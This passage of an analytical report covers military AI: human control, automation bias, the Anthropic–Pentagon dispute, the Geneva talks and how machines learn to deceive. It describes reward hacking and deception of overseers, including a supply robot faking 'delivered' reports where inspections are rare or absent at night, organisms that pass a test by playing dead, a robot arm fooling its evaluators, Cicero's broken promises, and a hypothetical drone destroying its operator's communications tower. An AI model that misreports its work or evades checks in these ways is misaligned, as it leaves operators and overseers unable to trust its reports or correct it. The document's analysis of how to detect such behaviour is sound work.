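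Whether she has meaningful control depends on what she knows about the rectangle. Suppose civilian tractors enter it at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives while the drones are hunting is 22 per cent if they hunt for half an hour and 4 per cent if they hunt for five minutes. A short time limit therefore gives her real control over the risk, but only if she has good information about the traffic. She may have it in a desert, but she could hardly know what the drones would meet in a town. The 40 drones also do not provide 40 independent checks if they share what they find, because one drone's mistake about a tractor could send several others to attack it.

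If software proposes a target every ten seconds and an operator approves or rejects each one, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous because the operator selects every target. It therefore does not need the senior review. The directive requires an interface that lets operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", but it sets no minimum time for making them. Article 36 described almost exactly this arrangement when it wrote about people who press buttons when a computer prompts them.

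Soldiers may already have approved targets chosen by a machine with little review. For *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham interviewed Israeli intelligence officers about software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the officers knew the software was wrong in roughly a tenth of cases. The Israeli military disputes this account and says its analysts must examine each target independently.

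The case with a human in every decision may thus give people less control than a well-bounded swarm does. The directive's categories don't reflect this because they depend on who selects the target, not on how well that person can judge it.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence. It can make people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow a wrong recommendation even when they have better evidence.

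Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested for both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students performed a simulated flying task in which they watched a set of gauges and had to respond to certain readings. One group had only the gauges, while the other also had a computer that monitored the gauges and signaled when to act. The researchers told the second group that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

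On a few occasions the computer failed to give a prompt when it should have. Students who had the computer missed 41 per cent of these events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. On other occasions the computer recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, and the students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time.

These were students in a laboratory, and no lives depended on their decisions. Properly trained soldiers may do better, but the students had a perfect source of information on the same screen, which an operator in a war seldom has. An operator who saw 360 proposed targets in an hour, 5 per cent of them wrong, would approve about 12 of the 18 wrong targets if she accepted wrong advice as often as the students did.

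People's experience with AI seems to affect how much they rely on it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered them advice from a human or an AI system and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course for operators might therefore increase overreliance.

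This deference can come from good judgement as well as laziness. Suppose the machine is right 99 per cent of the time and the operator 95 per cent, each choosing between "enemy" and "not an enemy", and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the machine is right 84 per cent of the time. An operator who notices this will sensibly learn to give way. But if she always gives way, she catches none of the machine's mistakes, and her review has no effect on the decisions.

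The operator often sees only what the machine's sensors and software have selected, so she has little basis for disagreeing with it. Officers also have a reason to defer to the machine. One who overrules a correct warning and loses a ship will struggle to justify the decision, while one who follows a wrong recommendation can point to the procedure, as the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado could. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in such a position a "moral crumple zone" because she absorbs the blame for a system she had little influence over.

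An operator is most useful when she knows something the machine does not, such as a radio report that friendly troops have entered the area. An army could test how well she catches the machine's errors by inserting known false targets into her queue during exercises, much as airport security services slip images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures their screeners examine. If she approves most of the false targets, her approval offers little protection in combat, even if regulations require it. This all assumes that the machine's errors are unintentional, and an operator would find deliberate deception even harder to catch.

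### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Early in 2026, a disagreement over who sets the limits on military AI became a legal dispute. US forces were already using Anthropic's model Claude, and the company was negotiating a $200 million contract. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

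Anthropic argues that AI models are not reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, and it opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of rights. The objection to autonomous weapons rests on current technology, so better models and tests could in principle overcome it.

The Pentagon holds that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic's restrictions left the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations. They also said the government acted because Anthropic refused contract terms, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

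In February the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic was the first American company to publicly receive this label under a law meant to protect military systems from foreign sabotage, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). Anthropic sued on 9 March. Later that month Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

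Lin ruled for Anthropic again in August and called the designation "illegal and baseless". But the department had made a separate designation under another law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the law in the California case focuses on adversaries who might sabotage a system, while the law in the Washington case covers any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation.

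The majority in Washington had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. It held that the designation depends on what the company does, not why, and that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but it does not bar the model from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it disagreed and was considering further review (*Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The California ruling remained in force.

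Both courts ruled on what the government may do to a supplier that will not help build autonomous weapons, not on whether such weapons are acceptable. Both parties can claim to be defending human control, but they mean different things by it. Anthropic wanted a person to take part in each decision to attack. The department wanted that choice to belong to commanders who answer to an elected government, unrestricted by a company's contract or software. The department's argument about authority is strong in a democracy, but it does not rebut the argument about reliability, because commanders can have the authority to use a weapon that does not work reliably.

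### The talks in Geneva

International negotiators have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. Negotiators disagree over whether to add prohibitions and limits specifically for these weapons.

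Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met from 16 to 20 November 2026. The experts left open whether it would be legally binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules, and around 100 countries supported such rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a single objection could have blocked the proposal.

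LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed tougher limits by drawing out the proceedings. It also counts Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or could accept one, even though Ukraine's army depends heavily on drones.

Early on 21 November, the delegates reached a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", but it falls well short of the binding instrument that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite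 lack of binding treaty* (2026)).

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a rule could allow a swarm that attacks tanks in a desert, with limits on its area and duration, but would ban one that targets soldiers, however accurate it was. The rule might not apply at all when an operator has ten seconds to approve each target, because a person formally makes every selection. To cover that case, negotiators will have to regulate the conditions under which people approve attacks as well as the machines.

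States that lose patience with consensus negotiations could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind two of the armies it was most meant to restrain.

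## What counts as deception by a machine

Suppose a supply robot sends the message "delivered" while its load of ammunition lies in a ditch. A switch on the cargo bed may have stuck, or an enemy transmitter may have fed the robot a false position, so that it unloaded in the wrong place. Or the robot's software may send "delivered" after every run because that message earned points in training, whether or not the load arrived. The operator is misled in all three cases, but repairing the switch will not help if the training was at fault. Only the third case could reasonably be called deception by the robot, and even that depends on the definition.

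### Definitions with and without intent

Bond and Robinson (1988), in *The evolution of deception*, define deception as "false communication to the benefit of the communicator", which is broad enough to include animals. Under this definition, a harmless hoverfly with a wasp's stripes deceives birds, although it has no understanding of what birds think. Heather Roff quotes the definition in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception* (2020) and points out that it may exclude deception for somebody else's benefit. Her example is a robot butler that answers "Very nice" when its owner asks how he looks.

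Barton Whaley, who studied deception in war, included intent in his definition. In Roff's summary, he counts information as deceptive when the sender provides it to manipulate someone. This definition covers a general who plants false plans on a courier, but not the hoverfly. It may not cover machines either, because such intent seems to require a *theory of mind*, an understanding that others have beliefs and aims of their own. Roff thought the AI systems of 2020 lacked one. She argued that they could still learn to hide information or supply false information, without understanding what deception is, if training rewarded the behaviour.

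In *AI deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) say that a system deceives if it regularly gives others false beliefs for some purpose other than conveying the truth, whether or not it intends to deceive. In the paper's preprint (2023), they argue that nobody has to settle whether AI systems literally have beliefs or goals. For managing risk, they think it matters more whether a system regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human. Some critics say that a language model merely plays roles, but Park and colleagues reply that deceiving can be one of the roles it learns.

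Their definition is probably too broad. They apply it to language models that repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, because developers trained the models to imitate human text. But the models would have scored just as well in training if no reader had believed the claim, so repeating it looks more like ordinary error.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2023) put intention back, but defined it through behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate their definition. One agent deceives another about some proposition if:

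1. it intentionally causes the other agent's decision;
2. the other agent has a false belief about the proposition;
3. it does not believe the proposition itself.

In this sense, an agent believes that a bridge is intact if it acts as though it had observed an intact bridge and would have acted differently after observing a broken one. It intends an outcome if the outcome explains its choice, meaning that the agent would have been content to do something else if the outcome had been certain anyway.

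Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game. A defender has a 90 per cent chance of being strong, and only the defender knows whether it is. It can hold its position or retreat. The attacker sees this move, then decides whether to attack, which benefits the attacker only if the defender is weak. The defender scores 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for making the move that suits its strength (holding if strong, retreating if weak).

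A weak defender that retreats reveals its weakness, is attacked and scores 1. If it holds, it scores 2, because the attacker knows that nine defenders in ten are strong and leaves it alone. The test for intention is what the weak defender would do if the attacker's decision were fixed at "no attack". It would then retreat and score 3, so it holds only to keep the attacker away. The attacker acts as though the defender were strong, which is false. The defender holds whether it is strong or weak, so it does not act on a belief that it is strong. All three conditions for deception are met, and they would also be met if both players were computer programs.

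Engineers can run this test on software by changing the payoffs in a simulation. It works well for a game with two moves. Sahbane and colleagues' program checks every possible setting, which they warn might become intractable in larger problems, and a robot on a real road faces far too many settings to list.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *AI Deception*, again define deception by its effects. They call a signal deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that differs from the sender's, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. The belief need not be false. If a robot's data indicate mines and it reports a clear road, the report can count as deception even if the road turns out to be clear. Ward's definition excludes this case because the operator's belief is true. Testers have reason to prefer the broader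 definition, since the same behavior could get someone killed when the road is mined.

The philosophers Artiga and Paternotte (2017) hold in *Deception* that the function of a deceptive state is to misinform. This suggests a practical criterion for machines. A machine's behaviour is deception if it produces a false belief in another party and if evolution, training or somebody's choice favoured the behaviour *because* it does so. This requires no theory of mind. Engineers can test for it much as they would test for intention under Ward's definition, by removing the false belief and checking whether the behaviour would still have been beneficial.

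### Errors, surprises and fooled sensors

The software agent that ran to the right instead of fetching a coin also left its testers with a false belief, but it did not deceive them. It would have scored just as well if they had known what it was doing, so their mistake did not affect its training.

Chen and colleagues suggest how to tell deception from hallucinations, the confident fabrications of language models. A deceptive signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the sender grows, recurs in similar situations, and changes what the receiver believes and does, which experimenters can check by intervening. The researchers place errors that happen to benefit the model between plain error and deception. One example is an invented reference that impresses a user. The benefit is accidental at first, but if developers then train the model on the user's approval, inventing references may become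 a habit, and what began as a mistake can turn into deception.

Deception is also different from unpredictability. A drone that swerves round a bird may alarm its operator without giving her any false belief. A decoy transmitter that repeats the same false signal every ten seconds is predictable but still deceives the enemy. A deceptive machine can even look unusually dependable. If testers had counted 300 successful supply runs from the robot's own "delivered" messages, the upper bound of 1 per cent would apply to how often the robot failed to send the message, and the testers would know very little about how often the ammunition arrived.

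When an enemy fools a robot's sensors, the enemy is the deceiver, not the robot. During the Vietnam War, communist soldiers left bags of urine beside American devices that detected people by smell, drawing bombs onto empty jungle. The altered photograph of a lion that a network labelled a library is a laboratory example of the same trick. Roff observes that much of the work on AI and deception is about how to fool AI systems and how to defend them, which is a different problem from software that learns to mislead people.

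A robot that has been deceived can send the same false report as one that has learned to deceive. If an enemy's false satellite signals cause a robot to unload in the wrong place and report "delivered", the robot is passing on the enemy's falsehood. Engineers could protect it by adding a second way of finding its position, such as matching camera images to a map, but this would not stop false reports from a robot whose training rewarded them.

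### False messages and missing ones

Roff divides deception into acts of commission, in which a system does something misleading such as sending false information, and acts of omission, in which it withholds information or hides. She imagines a badly specified tax assistant that leaves some income off a return to reduce the bill. A military robot could deceive by commission if it broadcast a false position, or by omission if it switched off its radio so that the enemy assumed nothing was there.

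Omission is probably harder to catch on one's own side than a false report, because a missing warning leaves nothing to compare with the facts. A robot might switch off its mine detector to save power, drive down the road and truthfully report "no mines detected". A definition limited to false statements would miss this, which is one reason Chen and colleagues reject such definitions.

Many omissions are innocent. A robot with a weak radio link may transmit only one camera image in ten because its engineers wanted to save bandwidth. The operator does not see the other nine, but the engineers did not intend to mislead her.

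### Four hard cases

Suppose an inflatable tank draws an enemy missile. Bond and Robinson's definition does not fit if the tank is the communicator, because the tank gains nothing from its own destruction. The soldiers who inflated it do benefit, and they intended to mislead the enemy. Sahbane and colleagues also require an agent to be something that would behave differently if its actions had different effects, which rules out the tank. The deceiver is therefore the commander, who uses the decoy as a tool. An uncrewed vehicle is also a tool if it plays recorded radio traffic because a programmer wrote a routine for it.

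A corroded cable makes a mine detector report "clear" over every stretch of road. The error is systematic and could kill people, but the corrosion didn't arise or persist because it reassured operators. None of the definitions counts this as deception by the sensor. If the manufacturer noticed the fault during trials and kept quiet because fast clearance impressed the buyers, the manufacturer is deceiving the buyers, but the sensor still isn't deceiving anyone.

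In simulation, a swarm of drones earns points for reaching its target and loses points for every drone shot down. It learns to fly low behind hills, where radar cannot detect it. Roff gives a swarm that learns to escape detection as an example of deception that an army might want. Whether this swarm deceives depends on why the enemy holds fire. If the radar crew see an empty screen and conclude that no drones are coming, the drones survive because of a false belief. The drones would take a shorter, higher route if the crew were guaranteed not to fire, so the swarm also meets Ward's test for intention. But if the crew know the drones are behind the hill and cannot hit them, the swarm is using the hill as cover and has not deceived anyone.

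A hypothetical supply robot delivers 80 loads out of 100, and its training awards a point for every "delivered" message that an operator accepts. Accurate reports would earn it 80 points, but reporting success every time earns 100. If a camera at the drop-off point showed the operator which reports were false, those reports would earn nothing. They earn points only because she believes them, so this is deception by the practical criterion and by Park and colleagues' definition. It also fits Bond and Robinson's definition if points count as a benefit. It is doubtful that it fits Whaley's, because the software may have no concept of an operator.

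If a program awards the point automatically and nobody reads the message during training, the last case becomes *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Chen and colleagues allow the scoring program to be the receiver, which would make some reward hacking deceptive. This stretches the meaning of deception, since a program that counts messages has no beliefs for the robot to make false. The distinction makes no difference to a unit waiting for ammunition, because an operator will read those messages and believe them once the robot is in service.

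### Enemies, operators, testers and developers

The same behaviour can be welcome or alarming depending on whom it misleads. Armies want to deceive enemies. A decoy that costs a few thousand dollars and absorbs an expensive missile is a good bargain, and a swarm that hides from radar is working as intended. Deception that a commander has ordered or permitted is *authorised deception*.

A robot can deceive its own side's operators, testers or developers, with different consequences. A false report to an operator can lead to a bad decision within minutes, for instance if a commander orders a unit to hold a position because she wrongly thinks it has ammunition. Deceiving a tester can affect every machine of that type, because the army may approve them all based on one result. If a robot falsifies its logs to hide failures, developers may leave the cause uncorrected and train the next version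 on false data.

A single message can reach several people. During an exercise, the operator reads "delivered", the tester records a success, and the developer later uses that record as training data.

A machine can also mislead its own side as a side effect. Drones that hide from enemy radar may also be invisible to friendly air-defence batteries. Their training did not favour hiding from friendly forces, so this is not deception of their own side, but the crews still need a warning. Whether software trained to deceive enemies becomes more likely to deceive its own side is a separate, empirical question.

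People sometimes deliberately deceive their own side too. For example, an army may put targets it knows are false into an operator's queue to see whether she catches them. It is deceiving her for a good reason, and the people who run the exercise have authorised it and can tell her afterwards.

### Ruses and perfidy

The laws of war permit a great deal of deception. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation among the lawful ruses. The main prohibition, Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an adversary to believe that he is "entitled to, or is obliged to accord, protection" under the laws of war, with intent to betray that confidence.

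Suppose a ground robot drives along a forest road at night, using a loudspeaker and a radio transmitter to imitate a column of tanks. The enemy moves its reserves to the wrong road, and the real attack comes elsewhere. This is a ruse, because it misleads the enemy about where the tanks are but not about whom the law protects.

Suppose an army paints a red cross on an evacuation robot and straps a dummy casualty to it. Enemy drone pilots let it pass, as the law obliges them to. The robot then reaches their trench and opens fire with a hidden gun. This is perfidy, because the robot kills by exploiting the pilots' respect for the law. The pilots will then be less inclined to spare the next robot with a red cross, which may be carrying a real casualty.

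Article 37 of Additional Protocol I covers only perfidy that kills, injures or captures. *Treachery and Perfidy*, a US Army course text, records that the Red Cross could not win support for an absolute ban. A robot that carried ammunition under a red cross without hurting or capturing anyone would fall outside the article, although other rules forbid misuse of the emblem. The United States has not joined the protocol. According to CCDCOE, the Pentagon's law of war manual suggests that feigning protected status to capture enemy personnel may be lawful.

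The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* describes a scenario with machines on both sides. An uncrewed convoy carrying drones for an attack meets an enemy algorithm trained to recognise protected status. The convoy induces the algorithm to comply with the law, then exploits that compliance. Perfidy relies on "belief", "confidence" and "trust", and *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (Velenczei, 2025) notes that lawyers have generally understood these to require a conscious mind.

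Ward's behavioural notion of belief would easily cover the algorithm, which acts as though it had observed a protected vehicle. A court might not accept a definition from computer science, but it could instead consider the commander who set the trap and the one who had ordered her machines to spare protected vehicles.

Intent is harder to establish when nobody planned the deception. A robot trained to survive might learn that enemy drones don't attack while its medical light is on, and keep the light on while it carries a gun. Its commander may not know about this the first time it happens, so it is hard to say who intended to betray the enemy's confidence. If she reads the incident report and sends the robot out again unchanged, she can no longer claim ignorance.

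Article 37 offers no protection to an operator whose own robot misleads her, since it concerns only the deception of adversaries.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) recounts the best-known story about a military machine turning on its own side. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a conference in London in 2023. In a simulated test, he said, a drone was assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and an operator made the final decision on each attack. Training had taught the drone to prefer destroying the sites. When the operator refused permission, the drone attacked the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

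The simulation never took place. The Air Force denied having run one, and Hamilton told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had published his remarks, that he "misspoke". The Society corrected its report and described the story as a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could not establish where the thought experiment originated.

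Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible and that the Air Force would not need an experiment to realise this. He has a point about the scoring rule, which has a loophole if the drone loses points for killing the operator but not for destroying the tower. But the drone could learn to use the loophole only if the simulation included a destructible tower and the drone attacked it often enough for the reward to affect its behaviour. A thought experiment cannot show how often that would happen in real training.

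The story as Hamilton told it does not describe deception, because the drone does not need anyone to believe anything false. Destroying the tower stops the order from arriving whatever the operator believes, so this is reward hacking by force. The Society's account of the talk does mention deception, but there the AI is the one deceived. Hamilton warned against relying on AI too much because it is easy to trick.

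A small change would turn the story into one about deception. The drone could receive a "no-go" order, report that jamming had garbled the message, and then attack. Or it could label a harmless radar as a missile site about to fire, so that the operator would give permission. In both versions the tower would still be standing, and the operator might well send the drone out again the next day.

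## How machines learn to deceive

Reinforcement learning can teach a system to deceive without anyone intending it. If the score depends partly on what a person believes, some actions will raise it by misleading that person, and training makes those actions more likely. A point for ammunition that only seemed to arrive changes the network's weights in the same way as a point for ammunition that did arrive.

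### When a false report pays

Take the supply robot that earns points for "delivered" messages, and suppose that inspectors now visit some of the drop-off points during training. After a failed run, the robot can send one of two messages. An honest "failed" earns 0. A false "delivered" earns 1 if nobody checks, but costs c points if an inspector finds the load missing. If inspectors check a share p of the runs, picked at random, a false report earns on average

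(1 − p) − pc = 1 − p(1 + c)

This is positive when p is below 1/(1 + c), so with a penalty of 4 points, the threshold is 20 per cent. If the robot fails 100 times and inspectors check 10 per cent of the runs, false reports earn 90 points and lose 40. If they check 30 per cent, false reports earn 70 points and lose 120.

The robot learns by trial and error, without calculating any of this. Its messages vary a little at random during training, so at first it might send a false report after one failure in 100. With checks at 10 per cent, false reports score better on average than honest ones, and each round of training makes them slightly more common. If the odds of a false report rise by 10 per cent per round, the robot will send one after more than 99 per cent of its failures by the hundredth round. With checks at 30 per cent, the odds fall. Given enough training, this simple model nearly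 always ends at one extreme or the other, so reducing checks from 21 to 19 per cent could eventually turn an honest robot into one that never reports a failure.

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every false report they check. If they miss half of them, they have to check 40 per cent of the runs. A penalty of 99 points would lower the threshold to 1 per cent, but a larger penalty also punishes honest mistakes. Suppose inspectors check 5 per cent of the runs with that penalty, and the robot's sensors indicate a delivery with a reading that is right only three times in four. Reporting "delivered" would lose a quarter of a point on average, so training favours "failed". The commander may then send a second robot down a dangerous road with ammunition the unit already has.

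Rewarding honest reports of failure has fewer side effects. If an honest report earns half a point and the penalty is again 4 points, the threshold drops to 10 per cent. A real delivery still earns more than a reported failure.

The timing of checks also matters. Suppose half the runs take place at night, and inspectors check half of the daytime runs but none of the night runs. The overall inspection rate is 25 per cent, above the threshold of 20 per cent, but the rate at night is zero. A robot with a camera can detect when it is dark, so it can learn to give false reports only at night.

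### Robots that hid their food

Very simple machines can evolve to mislead each other. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, simulated 1,000 small robots in groups of ten. They used artificial evolution. After each generation, their program kept the best-scoring fifth and bred the next generation from them with random changes. Like reinforcement learning, this makes high-scoring behaviour more common, but it selects whole robots rather than actions.

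Each group drove around an arena three metres square that contained a food source and a poison source. Both gave off the same red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. A robot gained points for time spent near the food and lost points for time near the poison. Each robot could flash a blue light that the others could see.

Robots faced no penalty for flashing their blue lights, but the flashes revealed where the food was. Robots gathered near the food, so even random flashing made that area brighter, and other robots evolved to drive towards blue light. Only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, so they competed for places. When the researchers let the flashing evolve too, robots that turned their lights off near food faced less competition and left more descendants. The information in the blue light peaked in generation 16 and then fell sharply.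 Over the last 10 of 500 generations, 61.5 per cent of the robots never lit up near food. These figures combine 20 separate runs of the experiment.

Nobody designed this behaviour, and nothing in a robot represented the information another robot had. Each robot's controller consisted of 33 adjustable numbers that linked 11 sensor inputs to two tracks and a light.

Calling this deception is debatable, because a robot that sees no light lacks information about where the food is but has not received false information. An earlier experiment by Floreano's group came closer to lying. Wagner and Arkin, in *Acting Deceptively*, report that genetically dissimilar robots, selected individually, evolved to signal food where there was none, while groups of similar robots evolved to cooperate. *After 150 years of watching*, an article on the study of animal behaviour, takes this as evidence that functionally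 deceptive behaviour may emerge in simple systems. That seems right, so a robot's simplicity does not guarantee that its signals are honest.

Mitri and colleagues' robots never hid the food completely. As flashing near food became rarer, robots followed the light less, so those that still flashed lost little by doing so. At the end of the experiment, 11.2 per cent flashed more than half the time they were near food. When the researchers cut the mutation rate a hundredfold, robots flashed a third less at the food, but the light revealed just as much about its location because more robots had gathered there.

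A system gains from deception only while somebody relies on its signals. It would also stop earning points for false "delivered" messages if operators ignored all its messages, but then the true ones would be useless too.

### Fooling the people and programs that keep score

A trained system can also mislead whoever is scoring it. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI had people watch pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and pick the better one. A separate network learned to predict their choices and supplied the score used to train the robots. The researchers wanted one robot arm to grasp an object. Instead, the arm learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

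The evaluators saw a flat image in which it was hard to judge depth. They approved of the pose, and training reinforced it. With a second camera at the side, they would have seen the trick and the pose would not have won approval, so training favoured the pose because of the false belief it produced. That makes it deception by the practical criterion, although nobody designed it and the arm needed no representation of the people watching. The arm deceived its own trainers, which makes it more like the supply robot than like the robots that hid food from competitors.

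In a 2020 collection of surprises from artificial evolution, Lehman and colleagues describe simulated organisms that learned to "play dead". The organisms were small programs that copied themselves, and the experimenters wanted to stop mutations from speeding up the copying. Their software tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it reproduced too fast. Some mutants evolved to recognise the test environment and not reproduce there, so they passed the test and then multiplied in the main simulation.

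The experimenters removed the cues that identified the test, but this only partly worked, because new mutants played dead at random. A mutant that plays dead half the time passes about half its tests. Repeating the test would have helped, since only about one such mutant in 1,000 would pass ten times in a row.

This behaviour evolved without anyone planning it, and the organisms did not need to represent a tester. The testing program they misled has no beliefs, but the experimenters relied on it and so for a while wrongly believed that they had filtered out the fast reproducers. An army that approves a robot because it passed an automated test is in a similar position.

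### False trails by design

Programmers can also build in deception deliberately, as Wagner and Arkin did with a grant from the US Office of Naval Research. In their guiding example, the enemy is about to overrun a military base, and a valuable robot there has to hide and leave misleading signs of where it went.

In a physical experiment, a small wheeled robot hid in one of three places and a second robot searched one of them. Coloured markers stood along the paths. The hider first drove to each place ten times and recorded which markers it knocked over, to estimate how a seeker would interpret a given pattern. To deceive the seeker, it set off towards one place, knocked over the markers that usually fell on that route, then turned towards another.

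The seeker went to the wrong place in 15 of 20 trials, which Georgia Tech's *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior* reports as a success rate of 75 per cent. This result alone is weak evidence, because a seeker that chose at random would be wrong two-thirds of the time and would have about a 30 per cent chance of being wrong in at least 15 of 20 trials.

The individual trials are more convincing. The hider knocked over the wrong markers in seven trials, including all five of its failures. In the other 13, it laid the intended trail, and the seeker went to the wrong place every time. A seeker choosing at random would be wrong in all 13 only about once in 195 such sets of trials.

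The hider learned which markers fell on which route, but Wagner and Arkin designed the deception. They also gave the hider an explicit model of the seeker, including the probability that it would search each place after seeing certain markers. In a separate simulation, they varied how much information the hider had about the seeker's sensors. This information is useful because a false heat signature, for example, works only on a seeker with an infrared sensor. The hider escaped 78 per cent of the time when it had no information about the sensors and 95 per cent when it had information about all of them. A model of the victim therefore helps, although the food-hiding robots deceived others without one.

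Arkin and his student Jaeeun Shim later programmed a robot to protect virtual supplies the way tree squirrels protect nuts. When a rival robot appeared, the squirrel robot began visiting empty stores. The rival's only information was that squirrel robots visit their stores, so the false patrols misled it about where the supplies were. According to IEEE Spectrum, the rival took 10.4 minutes on average to find and steal something, compared with 7.69 minutes without the deception. Arkin suggests that a robot guarding ammunition could use false patrols to gain time until reinforcements arrive.

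The robot follows a rule that starts its false patrols when a rival appears, and it has no similar rule for deceiving its own operator. Programmers can inspect, limit or remove such rules, but a learned habit is much harder to find and remove.

### Cicero's broken promises

In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy. The game's seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, so nobody can enforce a promise. Across 40 online games, Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once.

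Meta tried to make Cicero honest. One part of the system predicted what the other players would do and planned Cicero's moves. A language model trained on human players' messages then wrote messages to fit that plan, so they were meant to reflect what Cicero planned at the time.

Park and colleagues found several deceptions in the published games. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea, then told England that it would help if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they could attack.

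Cicero may have broken some of its promises because its plans changed. It revised its planned moves as the negotiations went on, so it could make an offer that fitted its plan and then find a better move. The North Sea case is harder to explain this way, because Cicero made the agreement with Germany first.

Cicero deceived human opponents in a game that permits lying, so it broke no rules, but its developers had tried to prevent the deception. Of the learned cases so far, Cicero came closest to representing other minds, because it predicted other players' moves partly from what they had said. However, predicting a player's next move is not the same as explicitly recording what that player believes. The case also shows that tying a system's messages to its current plan is not enough to make it keep its promises.

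### Feints, hidden routes and decoys

Recent work on uncrewed vehicles includes both unplanned and planned deception. The clearest unplanned case is a drone that learned to feint. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained two simulated drones against each other, a pursuer carrying a net and an evader trying to stay out of it. Gavin works for the defence company Thales.

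The evader earned points for distance from the net and lost points for being caught by the pursuer, crashing, or flying too near the walls. Nothing in the score directly rewarded deception. After about an hour and a half of training on one computer, the evader had learned to dive, turn sharply, and feint after a sudden stop. In the smaller of two arenas, a simple pursuer that flew straight at the evader caught it in 58 per cent of 10,000 simulated chases, while a pursuer that had trained against it caught it in 79 per cent.

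A feint works by making the pursuer react to a movement that the evader does not continue. The evader's network received only current positions, speeds, orientation and distances to the walls, and had no built-in model of what the pursuer expected. Researchers could test whether the feint is deception by checking whether the evader still makes it against a pursuer that never reacts. Gavin and colleagues report no such test, so "feint" is their interpretation of the flight paths.

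In the larger arena, the pursuer trained against evasive opponents caught a hovering drone in only 21 per cent of attempts, while the simple pursuer caught it every time. The trained pursuer had seldom encountered a stationary target in training. In a real indoor flight, it caught a simulated evader seven times in 28 seconds. Both drones had perfect information about each other's position, which no drone has in war.

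*AgilePE* (2026) reports that real drones, after training against each other, dodged quickly and cooperated to flank opponents. These maneuvers can work even when the opponent understands what is happening, so the flights are evidence of learned tactics but not necessarily of deception.

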